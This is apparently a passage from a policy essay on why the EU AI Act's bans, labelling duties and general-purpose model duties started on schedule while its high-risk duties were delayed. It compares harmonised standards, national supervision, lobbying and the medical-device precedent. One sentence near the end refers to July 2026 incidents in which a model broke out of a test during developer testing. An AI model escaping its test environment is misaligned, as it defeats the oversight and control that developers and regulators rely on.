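The Act's original bans applied from 2 February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force. They prohibit certain uses of AI and cover every company and public body that supplies or uses it. For example, an employer may not normally use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces. The bans took effect without a supporting harmonised standard, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later, on 4 February.

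A ban is easier to put into effect than a requirement to build something well, because a firm can comply by not selling the product, without a test method or an assessor. Some borderline cases are difficult, but most firms don't face them.

The 2026 ban on systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material is a harder test. Even if the provider does not intend a system for this purpose, the ban applies when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The amending regulation suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

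An image-generation company therefore faces much the same problem as the firm with the CV tool. It has to decide how much protection is enough under a vague legal phrase, and it too had no harmonised standard. In the same act, legislators gave the CV firm 16 more months because its standards were missing, but gave the image-generation company only about four months, from 27 July to 2 December 2026.

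So vague wording did not by itself make a delay necessary. Part of the difference is that the image company can at least recognise a failure, because testers can try to make the system produce a forbidden picture and see whether they succeed. If the CV tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the firm still has to work out whether that is a failure. The difference is also political, because legislators considered these images an urgent harm and accepted some legal uncertainty for companies in order to stop them. They were not willing to do that for unfair hiring software.

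### The labelling duties covered many firms

The Act's transparency duties for AI content took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the 2024 text. Companies must tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI, label deepfakes, and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated or AI-altered content so that software can detect it. These duties apply to many companies besides the leading model developers, including those that run customer-service bots or sell image editors.

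As with general-purpose models, a voluntary code set out the details of the labelling duties. According to the European Commission, more than 180 organisations had signed it when the duties began, compared with 21 full signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code at about the same time. If the Commission finds the labelling code inadequate, it can adopt binding common rules instead.

Of the transparency duties, only machine-readable marking got extra time. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. A company can tell users they are talking to a chatbot by adding a line of text, but it may have to rebuild part of its software to mark every image or audio file. The extra time fits the idea that new engineering causes delay, though four months is much less than the high-risk duties got.

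| Rules | Who they cover | Source of the detail | Who supervises | Began on the 2024 date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Anyone supplying or using AI | The Act and Commission guidelines | AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor | Yes |
| Labelling duties | Many firms with similar tasks | Voluntary code and Commission guidelines | Same three bodies | Yes, with four extra months for marking by existing systems |
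| Model duties | Few firms with similar products | Voluntary Code of Practice, Commission guidelines and template | AI Office | Yes |
| High-risk duties | Many firms with varied products | Harmonised standards and Commission guidelines | Mostly national authorities | No |

(The European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI that the EU's own institutions use.)

The bans and the labelling duties both concern what people do with AI, and both started on time, which is evidence against the claim that rules on uses are inherently slower than rules on models. They also show that a rule can cover many firms without being late. How much the right requirements vary from one product to another seems to matter more. An image editor and a video generator can follow broadly similar instructions on marking, but a CV tool, a border-control system and a medical scanner need different tests and can tolerate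 different errors.

The number of people involved in the drafting doesn't explain much either. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed to the Code, while about 200 people registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen. But the Code's participants commented on drafts and 13 experts then decided what to write, whereas JTC 21's members had to agree with one another.

The small number of developers probably helped the Code indirectly. Its experts could let each company define its own acceptable risk because the AI Office could then ask a handful of companies to justify their definitions. This approach would be much harder to supervise with thousands of providers of high-risk systems.

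### Missing national authorities did not stop other rules

National authorities share responsibility for the bans and the labelling duties, and both took effect before many countries had all their authorities in place. Market surveillance under the Act began only in August 2026, 18 months after the original bans took effect. The European Commission said in August that effective enforcement would depend on countries naming their authorities and giving them enough resources.

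Legislators can therefore start a duty before every country has an authority ready to enforce it. They did the same with the duties for general-purpose models, which applied for a year before the Commission could impose fines. The lack of national authorities explains well why enforcement will be patchy, but it explains less well why the high-risk duties did not begin at all.

The AI Office's new powers provide another test of this explanation. Under the 2024 text, the office could already supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The 2026 amendment made the office the only supervisor of such systems and extended this to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same group, so a developer can't change supervisors by moving its hiring tool into a subsidiary.

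For these systems, the AI Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority and can make a provider's commitments binding. Providers of high-risk systems under its supervision will report serious incidents to the office, which must pass the information to the authority in the provider's country. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

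The missing standards seem to have been a more important reason for the delay than the national authorities. The legislators gave all Annex III systems the same new date, including those under the AI Office. If the national authorities had been the main reason, the legislators could have kept the August 2026 date for the systems under the AI Office and postponed only the others. The standards were missing for both groups. This isn't conclusive, because the legislators may also have wanted to avoid regulating a model developer's CV tool 16 months before a competitor's.

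### Whether the amendment shows a preference for central supervision

The amendment centralises supervision only for some companies. Besides the exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, national authorities still supervise certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also supervise most organisations that only use a system, and firms that build a product, such as a CV tool, on another company's model.

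The reasons given in the amending regulation are coherence and the wide reach of these systems. It does not present the AI Office as a replacement for national authorities that were late. A developer's model and its chatbot raise many of the same questions, so it makes sense for one office to handle both. In the same regulation, legislators took the opposite approach to AI in machinery, moving it from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements to the law for that sector.

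EU lawmakers seem to have wanted each company to have fewer supervisors, and the AI Office was the obvious choice for companies it already supervised. Choosing it is some evidence that lawmakers trusted the office, but not that they would have had it supervise all high-risk systems if they could start again.

Central supervision wouldn't remove every bottleneck. If a system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission has to hand the work to notified bodies. A shortage of notified bodies would therefore delay these systems too. The amendment also requires the office to have adequate resources, but this depends on the EU's normal budget process.

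### Medical devices were late for some of the same reasons

The EU adopted its Medical Devices Regulation in April 2017 and planned to apply it from May 2020, but postponed that date by a year because of the pandemic. A second postponement, in March 2023, is a much closer parallel to the AI Act. Manufacturers with certificates under the old rules had until May 2024 to obtain new ones, but the notified bodies lacked the capacity to assess all the devices in time. The EU feared that hospitals would lose products they needed, so it extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

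Harmonised standards were also late. Smith notes that the delays led companies to use "state-of-the-art" standards without waiting for official ones. In January 2026, more than four years after the regulation began to apply, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) was still changing the list of harmonised standards, with standards on subjects such as sterilisation and neurosurgical implants.

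Most of these devices contain no AI, so the EU's product rules can be late even when no new technology is involved. The case also shows that the EU can apply a product law before all its standards are ready. The more urgent problem in 2023 was a lack of assessors, which makes medical devices a good precedent for facial-recognition software but a weaker one for the CV tool, whose provider does its own assessment.

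The 2023 extension also came with conditions. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it had a new quality management system and had applied to a notified body by May 2024, and had signed an agreement by September. The AI Act's postponement had no such conditions, so firms that had not prepared got the same extension as firms that had. The EU could have required firms, for instance, to begin keeping logs or to document their bias tests by August 2026.

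The first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, took about as long as the first one for the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act appeared in the Official Journal on 20 November 2024, and its first standard came out two days short of two years later, on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the AI Act's first standard, EN 18286, exactly two years after that law's publication. Two standards are a small sample, but the similar timing suggests that AI is not the only cause of the delay.

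### Lighter duties and lobbying explain less

Some of the duties were familiar to model developers, since many had published safety frameworks before the Code existed. The large developers were slowest to publish training-data summaries, which were a new requirement and covered information they had reasons to keep private. Existing practice therefore helps to explain how well companies complied. It is less useful for explaining when the duties took effect, because the duty to publish summaries began on time with the others.

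Medical device makers don't fit this explanation well. They already manage risks, keep technical files and work with assessors, so they have more relevant experience than most software firms. Yet the duties on AI in their products begin in August 2028, eight months after those on the CV tool. Legislators were concerned about overlapping rules, so an established compliance system can even be a reason for delay.

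Lobbying alone can't explain the difference either. The companies behind the July 2025 letter asked for a pause on both sets of duties but got one only for the high-risk duties. Developers of general-purpose models include some of the richest companies in the world, yet their duties kept the original date. Legislators also expanded the AI Act's bans in the same law that postponed the high-risk duties.

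Pressure probably mattered more to how the EU responded once the standards were late. Companies had asked for a longer pause, and the late standards gave the Commission an easily defended reason to propose one.

The model duties also started on time partly because legislators had scheduled them early. They had begun before the Commission proposed its amendment, so a pause would have meant suspending rules that companies were already supposed to follow. If the 2024 text had set August 2026 as the starting date for models too, developers might well have got a delay.

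### Whether to regulate developers, models or uses

Some people conclude from difficulties like these that governments should concentrate on the companies building the most capable AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, citing the AI Act as an example. The costs fall on users first but also affect developers, because customers facing high compliance costs may decide not to buy AI. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, discusses the related idea that rules based on use often end up with a much broader scope.

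Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer rules that apply to a company once it spends more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, and they too would not rely mainly on rules for models. They argue that training compute is a poor trigger because newer models also improve through reinforcement learning and by taking longer over each answer. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the thresholds under discussion.

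Compute is also hard to count. A regulator has to decide, for example, whether to include the compute an older model used to generate training data for the new one, and whether to include the part of a training run that was repeated after a crash. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions can be answered, but that a law would have to answer many of them precisely and keep revising the answers.

The EU's experience supports part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. The AI Office could write to the relevant companies within weeks of gaining its powers, and much of the Safety and Security chapter concerns a company's procedures. But they explicitly exclude systems built for specific tasks, such as processing insurance claims. A rule triggered by a developer's research spending would not apply to the small software firm with the CV tool. Their proposal might improve the AI Act's rules for general-purpose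 models, which started on time, but it does not replace the delayed rules for high-risk systems.

Caputo (2025) gives a reason why rules on models may become harder to apply. When progress depended on ever larger training runs, regulators could track the few companies with enough computing resources and roughly predict how capable the next model would be. Caputo sees increasing evidence that this period is ending. So far, the change seems to have reduced the usefulness of the compute threshold more than the AI Office's ability to find developers, since only about a dozen companies are serious candidates to build frontier models. If many more firms could build such models cheaply, the AI Office would face some of the problems that national authorities have now.

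The case for regulating uses of AI is based on the view that harm arises from how a model is used. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argues that a model's creator can't ensure that nobody will use it harmfully, any more than the developer of a word processor could. Howard would regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. He also warns that if the creators of general-purpose tools are liable for every use, only big companies with large legal teams will be able to make them.

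An article in Fortune (2026) adds that no test before release can cover every tool a system might use or every context it might operate in, and it recommends continuous evaluation in the real world. That argument counts against rules that rely on a single check before sale, for either models or applications.

Howard is right about the CV tool. A developer can document its language model perfectly and still not know how a customer's software will rank applicants in a particular company, so someone has to examine the tool itself. But the incidents of July 2026 happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models, with no customer involved. Rules that applied only to uses would do little about a model that breaks out of a test, or about thieves who copy its weights.

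a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, also wants governments to regulate uses. It compares a model to a hammer: the law punishes a person who hurts someone with one, but does not set up a special regime for making hammers. The firm has an obvious financial interest in lighter rules for developers. Its argument that rules on development do not directly protect consumers still has some force, particularly for paperwork that only the AI Office sees.

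However, a16z wants to hold people legally responsible after they commit fraud or cause harm, whereas the EU's high-risk duties require the CV firm to look for discrimination before selling the tool. Liability is quicker to introduce because much of the law already exists, but like discrimination law, it mainly helps applicants who already suspect unfair treatment. People call both approaches "regulating uses", so the label is a poor guide to how fast a rule can take effect.

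The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, attributes the delay to the content of the high-risk duties. She thinks they demand too much and that the Digital Omnibus postponed them without fixing this. She is largely right about the Omnibus, which left most of the requirements for the CV tool unchanged. It is harder to judge from the delay whether the duties demand too much, because a requirement can also be late when nobody has explained how to meet it. Firms can't show which explanation is correct until they have a finished standard to try.

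### The case against the standards system

Smith sees the delay as part of a long-running pattern in which the committees that write standards for complex EU laws fall behind. His examples are medical devices, radio equipment, cement and machinery. The machinery standards have gone through several rounds of withdrawals and delays. On this account, the legislators' mistake was to set a fixed date for a process that rarely finishes on time.

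The Commission has partly accepted this diagnosis. In October 2026 it proposed a reform of the whole standards system, which Parliament and the Council still have to consider. According to EUbusiness, the reform would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and let other standards organisations help with urgent or specialised work. Companies could also use interim documents to support their claims of conformity before a full standard is ready. The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time from six years to four.

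Even at the new average of four years, a standard first requested in May 2023 would arrive in May 2027, nine months after the AI Act's original deadline. Interim documents would probably help more. If the CV firm could rely on an approved partial text about logging or bias tests, it could start work while the committee debated the rest.

*Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, warns that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty. It also finds that copyright questions remain unresolved. These are reasons to coordinate the two reforms, but they would not have prevented the Commission from writing a short specification for the AI Act, which already allowed one under certain conditions.

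ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, supports timely standards but does not want speed to weaken inclusiveness or transparency, according to CEN-CENELEC's summary, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC also wants clearer requests from the Commission, and wants standards to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions.

JTC 21's slow procedures made the delay worse, but a faster committee would still have had to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable in hiring, because the politicians had left that open. The Code's drafters faced a similar question about acceptable risk from frontier models and largely let the developers answer it.

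Of the five explanations, the most important seem to be how the rules were written and the variety of products they had to cover. The standards system alone doesn't explain the delays, because the Commission wrote the classification guidelines without JTC 21 and even the draft was 15 weeks late. Like the standards, the guidelines had to distinguish between many different uses, from job advertisements to exam marking.

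### Speed is a poor measure of protection

A rule can start on time because it requires little or leaves the difficult decisions to the companies it covers. The Code, for example, lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. If JTC 21 had let every provider define fairness for itself, it could probably have finished the bias standard much sooner. The firm with the CV tool would have had a clear procedure to follow, but applicants might have been no better off.

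The duties for general-purpose models also protect against different harms than the high-risk rules do. They may reduce the chance that criminals get help with a cyberattack, but they do almost nothing for a rejected job applicant. The model rules took effect first, but that does not mean they protected people better.

If the extra 16 months produce a reliable standard for detecting discriminatory tools, some of the wait for the high-risk rules may be worthwhile. But the standard will not help applicants rejected by a biased tool in 2027, and it may not help people rejected by an exempt tool years later.
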